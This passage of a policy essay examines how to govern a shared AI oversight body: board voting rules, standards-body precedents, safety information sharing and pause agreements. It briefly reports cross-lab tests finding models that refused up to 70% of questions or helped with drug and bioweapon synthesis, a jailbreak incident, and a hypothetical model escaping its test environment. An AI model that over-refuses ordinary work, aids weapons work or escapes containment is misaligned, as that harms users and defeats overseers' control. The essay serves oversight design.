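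A weakness of dual approval is that the industry can gain by refusing to approve anyone. Suppose the board has seven independents and five industry governors. Three industry governors can reject every candidate. After two independents leave, the sides are equal, and after a third leaves, the industry has a majority. With five-year terms, this could happen in only about two years. A hostile supervisor could produce the same result by vetoing every candidate.

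To prevent this, the law could let independent governors stay until their successors arrive. That would tempt the independents to reject every candidate and keep their friends in office, so the law should also set a deadline. For example, if no successor had been approved after 90 days, the nominating committee's first choice could take the seat.

This method can't produce the first independent governors, because there are no existing ones to approve them. Thomas suggests that the law either name them or set up a selection committee of industry, the supervisor, civil society and political representatives. The choice will have lasting effects, since the first independents will help choose their successors.

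Independence also needs a careful definition. FINRA's by-laws say that a public governor may have no "material business relationship" with a brokerage firm, but they don't define the phrase. Stoltmann and Edwards's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers on Wall Street. One first sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor later reclassified him as "non-industry" and then as public, although he worked for the same insurance company throughout.

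Stoltmann and Edwards wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so they had an interest in a board that was tougher on the industry. But InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) remarked that critics had raised the same concern before. A recent list of FINRA's public governors still includes a former chief financial officer of the brokerage firm Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. People like these know how brokers think, which is useful to a regulator, but they may also sympathize with brokers.

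In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call this problem "composition drift" and doubt that a board's makeup can ever guarantee independence. They would have separate institutions evaluate the models and would reserve seats for public-interest groups.

AI would make the definition even harder to write, because few people understand frontier training without having worked for a developer. A professor who has never been on a developer's payroll may depend on one for research grants or free computing power. A former employee may still own shares worth millions of dollars. The rules should cover all these ties and bar governors from working for a developer for a couple of years after they leave the board. This would shrink the pool of experts, but the board needs only a handful.

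A founder could also let outside groups choose members. When FINRA was set up in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator suggested that investor groups should help select its public governors. Hospitals, banks and consumer organizations could each nominate a member of an AI oversight body. These groups use AI models without selling them and would suffer from both careless testing and high prices. Many also buy from AI developers or receive donations from them, so the same rules on financial ties would have to apply.

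### What counts as a majority

Independent members can lose their majority on a board when a few of them are absent. FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors, not counting the chief executive. If the industry governors all vote together and the public governors all oppose them, the industry loses twelve to ten when everyone attends but wins ten to nine when three public governors are absent.

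The chief executive's vote changes how many absences the industry needs to win. If the chief executive sides with the public governors, three absences produce a ten-to-ten tie, so the industry needs a fourth. If the chief executive sides with the industry, two absences are enough.

FINRA's quorum rule doesn't prevent industry governors from outvoting public ones. Under *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote*, the board can act when a majority of its members are present, including at least half the public governors. It can therefore act without six public governors, who can't vote by proxy. If the ten industry governors then vote together, they can outvote the other six public governors and the chief executive. FINRA's industry governors come from small brokers as well as giant banks, so they probably disagree too often for this to be a constant danger. A few AI developers with similar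 businesses could agree more easily.

Adding government representatives creates a different problem. Suppose four officials join the twelve independent governors and ten industry governors. The board now has 26 votes, and 14 is a majority. The officials and industry governors together have 14, so a White House that wanted a quick deal with the developers could pass a rule that every independent governor opposes. Giving the chief executive a 27th vote wouldn't change this, because 14 would still be a majority.

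A stricter quorum would solve only the first problem. The board could require that the independents present outnumber the industry governors present, but that would not help in the second case, where everyone is present. The rule would also let the independents block any decision by staying away, as American state legislators sometimes do.

The table compares five voting rules. It assumes that each group votes as a bloc, and it leaves out the chief executive.

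| Votes needed | Can ten industry governors win if three of twelve independents are absent? | Can ten industry governors and four officials win against twelve independents? | Who can block a decision when all 26 are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of those present | Yes, by 10 to 9 | Yes, by 14 to 12 | Any 13 governors |
| A majority of all seats | No, they need 12 votes | Yes, they have the 14 they need | Any 13 governors |
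| Two-thirds of all seats | No, they need 15 votes | No, they need 18 votes | Any 9 governors |
| A majority of all seats and of the independents' seats | No | No | Any 13 governors, or 6 independents |
| A majority of each group's seats | No | No | 5 industry governors, 6 independents or 2 officials |

A two-thirds rule would give the ten industry governors a veto over every decision. Requiring separate majorities in all three groups would be worse, because two officials could block the other 24 governors. The fourth rule is the best of the five. A proposal would need at least seven independents to pass, and even all the independents together would need at least two votes from the other groups. The industry governors could argue and vote against a proposal but couldn't block it alone.

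The fourth rule could still cause deadlock, because six independents could block any decision and every empty independent seat would count as a vote against. The Federal Election Commission has had similar problems. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important decisions need four votes. The commissioners have often split evenly along party lines, and in 2019 and 2025 so many seats were empty that the agency couldn't act on most matters.

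Thomas suggests that the supervisor could break a deadlock over rules by asking the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and writing its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. This would give the governors a reason to compromise, unless one side expected to prefer the supervisor's rule. That side would only have to block any agreement and wait for the supervisor to write the rule.

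It would be simpler not to give the officials votes. If the government supervises the body, it can already reject a rule after the board passes it. Officials could still attend meetings and speak, so that the board would know their objections early.

### How steel companies packed a vote

The National Fire Protection Association, a private group, publishes a code for wiring American buildings safely, which many state and local governments turn into law with few or no changes. In 1980 a company that made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve its product. Nearly all conduit at the time was steel. An expert panel agreed to the change, which then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

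Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, according to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, published by Justia. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate.

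Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390, and would have won if five of the recruits had stayed at home. Its maker appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but hadn't broken them.

The plastic company sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages before trebling. The jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a high-rise building. The association approved plastic for buildings of fewer than three stories in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

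Allied argued that it had been trying to influence the law, which companies may do together. The Supreme Court rejected this defense by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body that included competitors, and Allied had controlled its decision instead of trying to persuade it. The Court also held that obeying the association's rules didn't protect Allied. A shared AI body without official authority would be in much the same position, so weak voting rules could expose its members to lawsuits.

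An AI developer couldn't recruit 230 new members to a body that admits only companies with frontier models. But it might move its models into several subsidiaries and claim a vote for each, so the founder should count a corporate group as one voter. The fire association now makes people wait 180 days after joining before they can vote at its technical meeting.

The steel companies also prepared their plan at another organization's meetings. *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the appeals court's opinion on OpenJurist, describes two gatherings of a manufacturers' trade association where everyone agreed to bring as many voters as possible. AI developers already meet in the Frontier Model Forum and under the White House Accord, and voting rules inside a shared body can't stop its industry governors from agreeing on their votes elsewhere.

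### How two officers misused a boiler code

A company can also get what it wants from a standards body without any vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers that nearly every state has adopted. In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. It had a short delay before the shutoff, unlike the device sold by the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

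John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the Supreme Court's 1982 opinion on FindLaw, James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a delay met the code. They worded it to get a negative answer. The society's staff passed the letter on to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. He avoided showing the reply to the rest of the subcommittee by calling it "unofficial".

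The reply went out on the society's stationery, signed by a full-time employee who had played no part in its substance. It implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers about the reply. When Hydrolevel complained, the subcommittee, which James by then chaired, confirmed the reply's main point. His part in the original letter came out only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for scrap value.

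The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society had gained nothing from their actions. The three dissenting justices noted that the society received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and warned that it might stop answering them to protect itself. Instead, the society began publishing the questions and its answers, and in doing so found and corrected a few technical errors.

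James worked for a manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, and Hardin worked for an insurer. The conglomerate ITT already had a controlling interest in the insurer and bought McDonnell & Miller within the same year, so James and Hardin were less likely to check each other than their separate employers might have suggested. A founder who wants balanced committees has to look at who owns the members' employers.

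An AI body would have to answer similar questions all the time. For example, a start-up might ask whether a new way of encrypting its model meets the security standard. If an engineer on loan from a competitor wrote the answer, the start-up could lose its biggest customers because of a few sentences. Thomas wants member companies to lend staff to the technical committees that draft the rules, which is a good way to get expertise. But the body's own employees should answer questions about how the rules apply, and a second employee should check each answer that affects a product's sales.

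### Weighted votes at ETSI and consensus at 3GPP

Companies and governments have voted together in the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) since 1988. Its statutes, published in its directives (ETSI, 2026), list eleven kinds of member, including manufacturers, network operators, universities, users and public administrations. The European Commission attends the general assembly but has no vote there.

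Larger companies have more votes, though not in proportion to their size. On ETSI's published fee scale, a company with €1 billion in relevant turnover pays €48,900 a year and has 10 votes. One with €10 billion pays €162,450 and has 29 votes, the same number as a company with €100 billion. A public administration's votes depend on its country's economic output. An additional member from the same corporate group can use the group's votes, so a company doesn't have to sign up its subsidiaries to gain influence.

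ETSI's members try to reach consensus before they vote. Several decisions then require 71% of the weighted votes. Suppose an AI body used the same scale and had five developers with 29 votes each and seven start-ups with 10 each. The five developers would have 145 of the 215 votes, or about 67%, so they would need at least one start-up to reach 71%. The start-ups could block a decision if all seven voted against it.

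This looks like a reasonable balance, but in 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all of a country's interested groups. An EU law passed later that year gave national standards bodies the decisions on standards that the Commission requests. Weighted voting may be acceptable when companies are agreeing on how their phones connect, but less so when governments rely on the result. One vote per corporate group is easier to defend for an AI safety body.

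The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. ETSI and six other standards organizations from Asia and North America run it, and companies join through one of them. The British Home Office and FirstNet, the US authority for emergency communications, have also taken part, working on features for police and firefighters.

3GPP's members seek consensus, which means that nobody maintains a serious objection, even if not everyone agrees. The meeting chair suggests a compromise, asks who still objects, and has the objectors work out another version. If this fails, the members can vote. Each has one vote, and a proposal needs 71% to pass. Big companies often hold several memberships through subsidiaries in different countries, which ETSI's group rule would discourage.

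Members rarely want to vote, because a standard that major manufacturers dislike is of little use. In 2016 they disagreed about how 5G phones should correct errors in the signal. Qualcomm and other companies favored one kind of code, while Huawei led support for another. The group chose the first for users' data and the second for control signals. Everyone accepted this compromise, though it was a little inefficient because every 5G phone has to handle both codes.

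A safety body could use the same method for test formats and incident reports, where most of the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. It is less suitable for deciding how much testing is enough. If one developer wants 90 days of testing and another wants 30, a compromise of 60 has no scientific basis. Any company that could delay consensus by objecting would also have a veto over rules it found expensive.

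### Which safeguards to adopt

American standards bodies have developed a fairly common set of protections. Each prevents some abuses better than others, and most of them take time.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | How it can slow the work |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry for qualifying companies | Established companies write rules while newcomers wait outside | More members raise more objections |
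| One vote per corporate group, and a waiting period | Packing a vote, as in *Allied Tube* | A newcomer may wait through the release of a whole generation of models |
| Balance between groups | A bloc of competitors outvotes everyone else | Empty seats can prevent a decision |
| Staff answers that a second person checks | An officer harms a competitor, as in *Hydrolevel* | Simple questions take longer to answer |
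| Appeals to someone outside the body | The board excuses a trick because nobody broke the rules | Losers can appeal just to gain time |
| Published votes and interpretations | Members hide favors and conflicts of interest | Staff must first remove confidential details |

Open entry needs protection against packing, because the steel companies used the fire association's openness to defeat the plastic company. Limiting each interest group's share of the votes would have helped there too. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, traditionally allows no single interest group more than a third of the votes on a safety standard. Under that limit, the industry could have only seven seats on a board of 22, instead of FINRA's ten. The independents would also have to come from several groups, such as researchers, business customers and consumer organizations, because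 twelve people from one group would exceed the limit.

An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can look beyond the wording of the rules. The fire association's board didn't do this in 1980, which is a good reason to send appeals to the supervisor instead. A rule that prevents serious harm should stay in force during the appeal, or a developer could avoid it for months by prolonging an appeal it eventually loses.

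Publishing votes would reveal whether the governors from Google and Anthropic always agreed, and whether an independent governor regularly sided with a former employer. But it would also let a company check that its governor had voted as instructed. The board could publish votes on rules, with reasons, but elect people by secret ballot. ETSI's board, for instance, uses a secret ballot to reconfirm a vice-chair if it can't reach consensus.

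The fire association revises its electrical code every three years, which would be far too slow for AI. Most of the delay comes from repeated rounds of comment and debate, which the oversight body could shorten for urgent changes. It could let a majority of all governors, including a majority of the independents, pass a temporary rule without a comment period. The rule would expire after 90 days unless the board had completed the normal procedure. The governors could then respond quickly to a new danger, and a faction that won a vote at a poorly attended meeting couldn't keep its rule for years.

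## Sharing safety information, tests and research

The members of an oversight body can't write sensible rules unless they know what has gone wrong at each company. They need warnings about attackers and their methods, which companies can share with little risk of forming a cartel. They also need to hear about each company's accidents and near misses, and any dangerous new ability a model has shown.

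Some information would mainly help developers collude, such as prices, costs, customers' names, training plans and release dates. Future dates are especially useful for this. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight large American airlines over a shared database of fares. It alleged that an airline would enter a fare increase with a start date some weeks away, watch whether its rivals entered the same one, and withdraw it if they didn't. The airlines settled. A shared calendar of model releases would let developers bargain over launches in the same way, without meeting to discuss them.

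### When a warning is also a business secret

If a developer finds that its unreleased model can plan every step of making a dangerous virus, rivals with similar models should check for the same ability at once. But sharing the finding also reveals how far ahead the developer is. Rivals might rush out their own models, or relax because they now know what they have to compete with.

A useful warning can leave out the developer's name, the size of the model, the training method and the launch date. Rivals need to know what the ability is, which test revealed it and which safeguards worked. Removing the name does little to hide the developer when only five companies could have built the model, so the warning should also go to as few people at each rival as possible.

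The timing of a warning should depend on whether rivals have to act before the release. If they already have models that might do the same thing, they need the warning immediately. If they are a year behind, the developer can tell the government first and its rivals later.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI doesn't belong to it, and neither do any start-ups, as Just Security points out. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a nonprofit of the legal type that American trade associations use. Its members fund it, and their representatives make up its operating board. It has no independent governors, but it has a policy against lobbying.

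In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to corrupt its training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them
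- "capabilities of concern", such as skills that would help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or that let a model act on its own

The third category could include the virus-planning model. The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. Most, such as repairing a company's own security flaws, are easy to tell apart from product work. Creating training data to fix known safety gaps is harder to police, because the same engineers may be training the next product.

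In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for prompts that could serve either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies.

Outsiders can't check how well the sharing works because the Forum hasn't published how many warnings its members sent, who sent them, how long they took or what anyone fixed as a result. One member could be receiving every warning and sending none. Felstead noted in 2025 that there were very few public details about how the sharing worked, and later updates describe its rules much better than its results. The Forum also says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law,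 but no official observes the exchange to confirm it. The Forum could answer most of these questions without revealing any jailbreaks if it published a yearly count of warnings and the typical delay before members received them, and had an outside lawyer conduct an audit.

Membership also doesn't guarantee that rivals will settle a problem among themselves. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, called Trump administration officials to report how its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies also called, and the model was offline by Friday night, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The security think tank CNAS adds in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and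 disable access to the model.

Amazon may have been entirely right to call. But a company that reports a rival's weakness to the government can gain customers as a result, and officials have trouble judging how serious the weakness is. Developers and governments had no agreed way to describe the severity of jailbreaks, so Anthropic has since proposed a framework for rating it. An independent tester should apply the framework, because Anthropic has an interest in how it rates the company's own models.

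### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, they relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Those two models resisted jailbreaks better than Claude, although in one test the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

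Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with drug synthesis and biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations, such as whistleblowing, that went beyond OpenAI's own priorities. This is a good reason to exchange tests, because a company tends to look for the failures it has already thought of.

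The exercise came too late to help with the models' release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the companies published their results in late August. The arrangement was also fragile. Briefly reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests over a terms-of-use dispute, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

An outside evaluator could run Anthropic's tests on OpenAI's unreleased model and send the results only to OpenAI. Anthropic wouldn't see the model or learn when the test took place, and OpenAI wouldn't see the questions. If the evaluator found a danger that affected other developers, it could warn them without sharing the rest of the results.

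### The exchange on distillation

The Forum's most commercially sensitive project concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but they object when a competitor secretly does so on a large scale, which they call adversarial distillation. The copy acquires many of the original's abilities but not its safeguards, as the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, explained to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

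In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Each developer sees only part of an operation. If 30,000 fake accounts are spread evenly over three developers, each one sees 10,000 and may not notice the pattern. Just Security mentions network addresses and "hashed" prompts among the evidence that would help. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

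Two months later Meserole testified that the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Its members had not discussed how to counter it (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Supporters of an antitrust exemption now cite this as their main example of useful work that the law has delayed.

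The claim is credible, because Meserole runs the exchange and was speaking under oath. But the companies that fund the Forum would benefit from more legal protection, and he didn't identify any exchange that lawyers had stopped or say how long the delay was. Bloomberg's report shows that work on detection had already begun. Antitrust fear probably slowed and narrowed the cooperation without preventing it. The Justice Department did little to reduce that fear. In April, its antitrust chief would say only that the project was "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

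Lawyers have good reason to treat sharing detection data differently from coordinating countermeasures. A developer that hears about a suspicious network address can still decide for itself what to do. If three developers agree to cut off the same customer, they are organizing a boycott, and they profit from having fewer cheap imitators. A start-up that buys thousands of answers from all three to compare their medical advice might appear to be distilling their models, and a joint ban could ruin it by mistake. The developers should share the evidence, decide separately and give the customer a chance to explain.

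In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) recommended measures against distillation, such as sharing threat intelligence, that also help with other threats. Toner also warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. That is a real danger here, because a company worried about copying has another reason not to disclose how its models work.

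Export controls are another legal obstacle, besides antitrust law, and Meserole also asked for guidance on them. American rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign colleague as an export, which could affect sharing with Google DeepMind, headquartered in London.

### What the chip makers shared

Other industries have gone much further than exchanging warnings. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH because they were losing the market to Japan. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department added about $100 million a year. More than half of the roughly 400 technical staff were on loan from the members. SEMATECH was not allowed to sell chips and did not design them.

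SEMATECH originally planned to develop manufacturing processes jointly, but its members were reluctant to reveal their best methods. It therefore turned to improving the equipment and materials they all bought from American suppliers. A chip maker could help improve a supplier's machine without telling its rivals how it would use the machine.

By 1993 American companies had regained the lead in worldwide chip sales. This was not all due to SEMATECH, because Intel's processors were selling extremely well and Korean companies were taking the memory market from the Japanese. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership reduced a company's own research spending by about 9%, which suggests that members were duplicating less of each other's work. Three members had left by 1993. Some smaller chip makers outside the consortium complained that its members got new equipment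 first. SEMATECH gave up federal funding after 1996 but kept operating.

Less duplication in AI safety research would save some effort, but it could also leave flaws undetected. When five teams look for the same flaw, one may find what the others missed. A joint project should therefore add to its members' own safety research, and members could promise not to cut their safety budgets when they join.

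### What the drug companies and phone networks shared

In 2012 ten large drug companies founded TransCelerate, a nonprofit that tries to make clinical trials more efficient. The members pay for it and lend it staff. They have produced a common template for trial plans, and they accept one another's training of the doctors who run trials, so doctors don't have to repeat it for every company. They have also pooled data on trial patients who received a placebo or standard treatment. Researchers can learn a lot about a disease from these data, which reveal nothing about the new drugs the companies hope to sell.

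The Innovative Medicines Initiative was a much larger partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Its two programs, which began in 2008 and 2014, had a combined budget of more than €5 billion. The EU paid about half, mostly to universities and small companies. The big drug companies contributed the rest, largely in staff time, laboratory work and data.

One of its projects, eTOX, collected old safety studies from 13 companies to help predict whether a new drug would be toxic. The companies didn't want to show each other everything, so a British nonprofit, Lhasa Limited, acted as the "honest broker" and controlled access to the confidential data. The project produced a database on nearly 2,000 substances. In a later project called MELLODDY, ten companies trained machine-learning models together without sharing their data. The models' predictions improved only modestly. AI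 developers could use the same method to train a common filter for jailbreaks without showing one another their users' conversations.

The industry strongly influenced what the Initiative studied. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2020 that the companies had turned down a European Commission proposal in 2017 to work on preparing for epidemics. Whoever contributes staff and data can easily end up choosing the research questions, and an AI partnership could neglect a danger because studying it would embarrass its members.

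Mobile operators share masts and radio equipment to save money, and European regulators have estimated that sharing the radio equipment reduces investment costs by about a third. But the partners also learn about each other's plans. If one operator asks for faster equipment on a mast, its partner knows that the operator is about to improve its service there.

The European Commission investigated T-Mobile and O2 for sharing mobile networks that covered most of the Czech population. It mainly worried that sharing gave each company less reason to invest in offering better service than the other. In 2022 it closed the case without deciding whether the companies had broken the law, after T-Mobile, O2 and the network company CETIN made binding commitments. They agreed to modernize equipment, and to charge reasonable prices when one partner wanted to upgrade alone. They also agreed to exchange only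 the information the shared network needed, and to keep it from spreading inside their companies. As in the diesel case, the Commission wanted each company to stay free to do better than its partners.

The successful parts of these ventures dealt with things every member needed but none sold as its own special product, such as a chip-making machine or a trial template. Members could still compete on the design of the chip or the drug itself.

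### Separating safety from product research

AI developers can't neatly separate safety research from commercially valuable research. OpenAI noticed in the joint tests that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to perform best on safety. Reasoning also makes a model better at mathematics and programming, so a company that taught its rivals to make models reason safely might give away much of its commercial advantage. Similarly, a model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell to customers such as law firms.

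Tests can also have two uses. A developer can use a set of difficult hacking problems to measure how dangerous a model is, or to train a model to hack better. The Forum's rules prohibit such training, but a rival would have trouble proving it had happened.

Some work is much easier to share. Developers could jointly build secure test environments and formats for incident reports, and pool examples of known attacks. Every member needs these, as with SEMATECH's equipment. When a safety technique also improves the product, publishing it is often better than exchanging it privately, because start-ups and academics get it too. Google already publishes a quarterly report on AI-related threats. Publication doesn't suit a jailbreak that nobody has fixed. A company that doesn't want to give away a valuable method should be free to license it or keep it, as long as it tells the other members about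 the danger the method addresses.

### One incident report from start to finish

Suppose a developer's unreleased model escapes from its test environment through a flaw in software that all five leading developers use. The developer stops the test, but its rivals are running similar tests and need to know the same day.

The members have already agreed in writing on what they may report and what they must leave out. The developer's safety team fills in a form that has no space for release dates, customers or prices, and sends it to an independent intermediary, which could be the oversight body's own technical staff. The Frontier Model Forum would need a different board to serve as the intermediary, because its members' representatives currently oversee it.

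An employee of the intermediary checks the report, removes the developer's name and any details of the model's training, and has a colleague reproduce the escape. By Monday afternoon the intermediary has warned the software's maker and the safety staff at the other four developers. Companies outside the body that use the same software should get the warning too if they accept the same rules. Otherwise they could make the same complaint as the chip makers outside SEMATECH.

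| Detail | Intermediary | Safety staff at rivals | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw and how to close it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A test that reproduces the escape | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's name | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model's size and training method | Only if the flaw depends on them | No | On request |
| Release date, customers and prices | No | No | Only through a separate legal request |

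The recipients may tell their engineers to install the fix, but they may not pass the report to anyone who decides on prices or launches. This is a problem because a company's safety experts usually advise on whether its own model is ready to launch. A recipient should still be able to say that a model has failed a safety test and must not be released yet, but for a few months after receiving the report, they should stay out of discussions about when to launch in response to competitors.

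On Tuesday the safety teams hold a call with a written agenda and an antitrust lawyer. An engineer asks whether the affected developer will still launch in March. The lawyer stops the discussion and records the question. Another engineer suggests that all five developers suspend their tests until the software's maker releases a permanent fix. That might be wise, but it would be an agreement among competitors, not just an exchange of information, so it has to go through one of the legal routes for a joint pause. Until then, each developer decides for itself whether to suspend its tests.

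The intermediary also counts such incidents for a public report. American antitrust agencies used to have a rule of thumb for hospitals that exchanged statistics on prices and wages. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five hospitals. No hospital could account for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023, but an AI body could still use it as a starting point for statistics on subjects such as the cost of safety testing. With only five leading developers, a single missing answer would make a figure unpublishable. The rule wouldn't work for urgent warnings, because the other developers can't wait three months to learn about a flaw. The intermediary has to protect competition by removing details from the warning instead.

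Finally, the intermediary keeps the original report, the edited version, a list of everyone who received it and the lawyer's notes from the call. The supervisor and the antitrust agencies can inspect these records at any time. A plaintiff might also obtain them in a lawsuit, so the members have a strong reason to follow the procedure.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if every warning they send can trigger a legal duty to report an incident. The law could avoid this by basing the duty on what happened, not on whether the developer told its rivals. In this example, the developer would have to report the escape to the government if it met the legal definition of an incident. Warning the other four on Monday would not create that duty or fulfill it.

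## Checking compliance and agreeing to slow down

Coordinating a slowdown is the hardest power for a shared body to exercise. Developers that agree to hold back their models are limiting output, as a cartel does, so they risk an antitrust suit unless a law protects them. Each could also gain by secretly breaking the agreement. If four developers stop training and a fifth carries on, the fifth may have the best model on the market when the slowdown ends.

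In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. As Felstead explains, Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had done so. Someone would also have to specify what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes.

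### The Alaga-Schuett scheme

The most developed proposal is the one by Alaga and Schuett, which ties a pause to a test result. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the ability and build safeguards against it.
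5. Work resumes once the models meet a defined safety threshold.

A pause triggered by a failed test is easier to justify than one that starts on an arbitrary date, because the developers know what went wrong and roughly what they have to fix. Its weak point is that developers can dispute which other models are "similar" enough to be paused too. Suppose one developer stops because its model can design a dangerous virus, and a rival has a model of the same size trained mostly on computer code. The rival will say its model isn't similar, and the developer that has already stopped will disagree.

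The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what happens to a developer that doesn't stop.

| Version | Why a developer stops | Who can check | What a cheater risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Journalists, employees and customers | Its reputation |
| Contract between developers | A promise to its rivals | The developers or someone they hire | A lawsuit from its rivals |
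| Common auditor | A promise to the auditor | The auditor | Whatever penalty the contract sets |
| Legal requirement | A statute | A regulator or its authorized testers | Fines and court orders |

A contract between developers to pause may be hard to enforce. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so a developer that broke its promise could argue that the pause was illegal from the start. A legal requirement to pause would avoid this problem, but Congress hasn't passed one.

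### When a promise to slow down holds

Economists have a simple way to calculate when such a promise will hold. Suppose a developer earns C each month if everyone complies. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, D, each month for the L months until someone detects it. Then the pact collapses, everyone races again, and the developer earns only P each month, which is less than C. The developer gives next month's earnings a weight of d relative to this month's. This weight is close to 1 for a patient company and much lower for one that may soon run out of money.

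A developer that always complies earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). One that cheats earns D for L months and P from then on, which adds up to [D(1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). Complying pays if it brings in at least as much as cheating, which simplifies to:

d^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

Let C be 10, D be 16 and P be 4. The right-hand side is then 6/12, or 0.5. If detection takes one month, the developer will comply as long as d is at least 0.5. If detection takes three months, d has to be at least about 0.79, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly 0.5.

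For a developer with a d of 0.7, complying is worth 33.3 in total. If detection takes one month, cheating is worth 25.3, so the developer would keep its promise. If detection takes three months, cheating is worth 39.6, and the developer would break it.

The calculation assumes that a cheater loses its advantage when the pact collapses, but a developer that trained in secret for three months still has the better model and can use it to build the next one. If this raised P from 4 to 9, and cheating took three months to detect, d would have to be about 0.95 for the developer to comply. If P reached 10, the developer would earn as much after the collapse as under the pact, and no amount of patience would make it comply.

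It also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. If the checker has a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each of five developers, the chance of at least one false accusation over a year is about 45%, and the pact could collapse although nobody had cheated. The checker should have to confirm a suspected breach before anyone reacts to it, even though this takes time.

The pact in the calculation has no end date, whereas a real pause might last 60 days. If detection takes three months, the pause will be over before anyone discovers the cheating, so threatening to end it won't deter a cheater. A regulator could instead fine the cheater afterward. A fine of a little more than 18, imposed at the time of detection, would cancel the gain from cheating in the open-ended example with a d of 0.7 and three-month detection.

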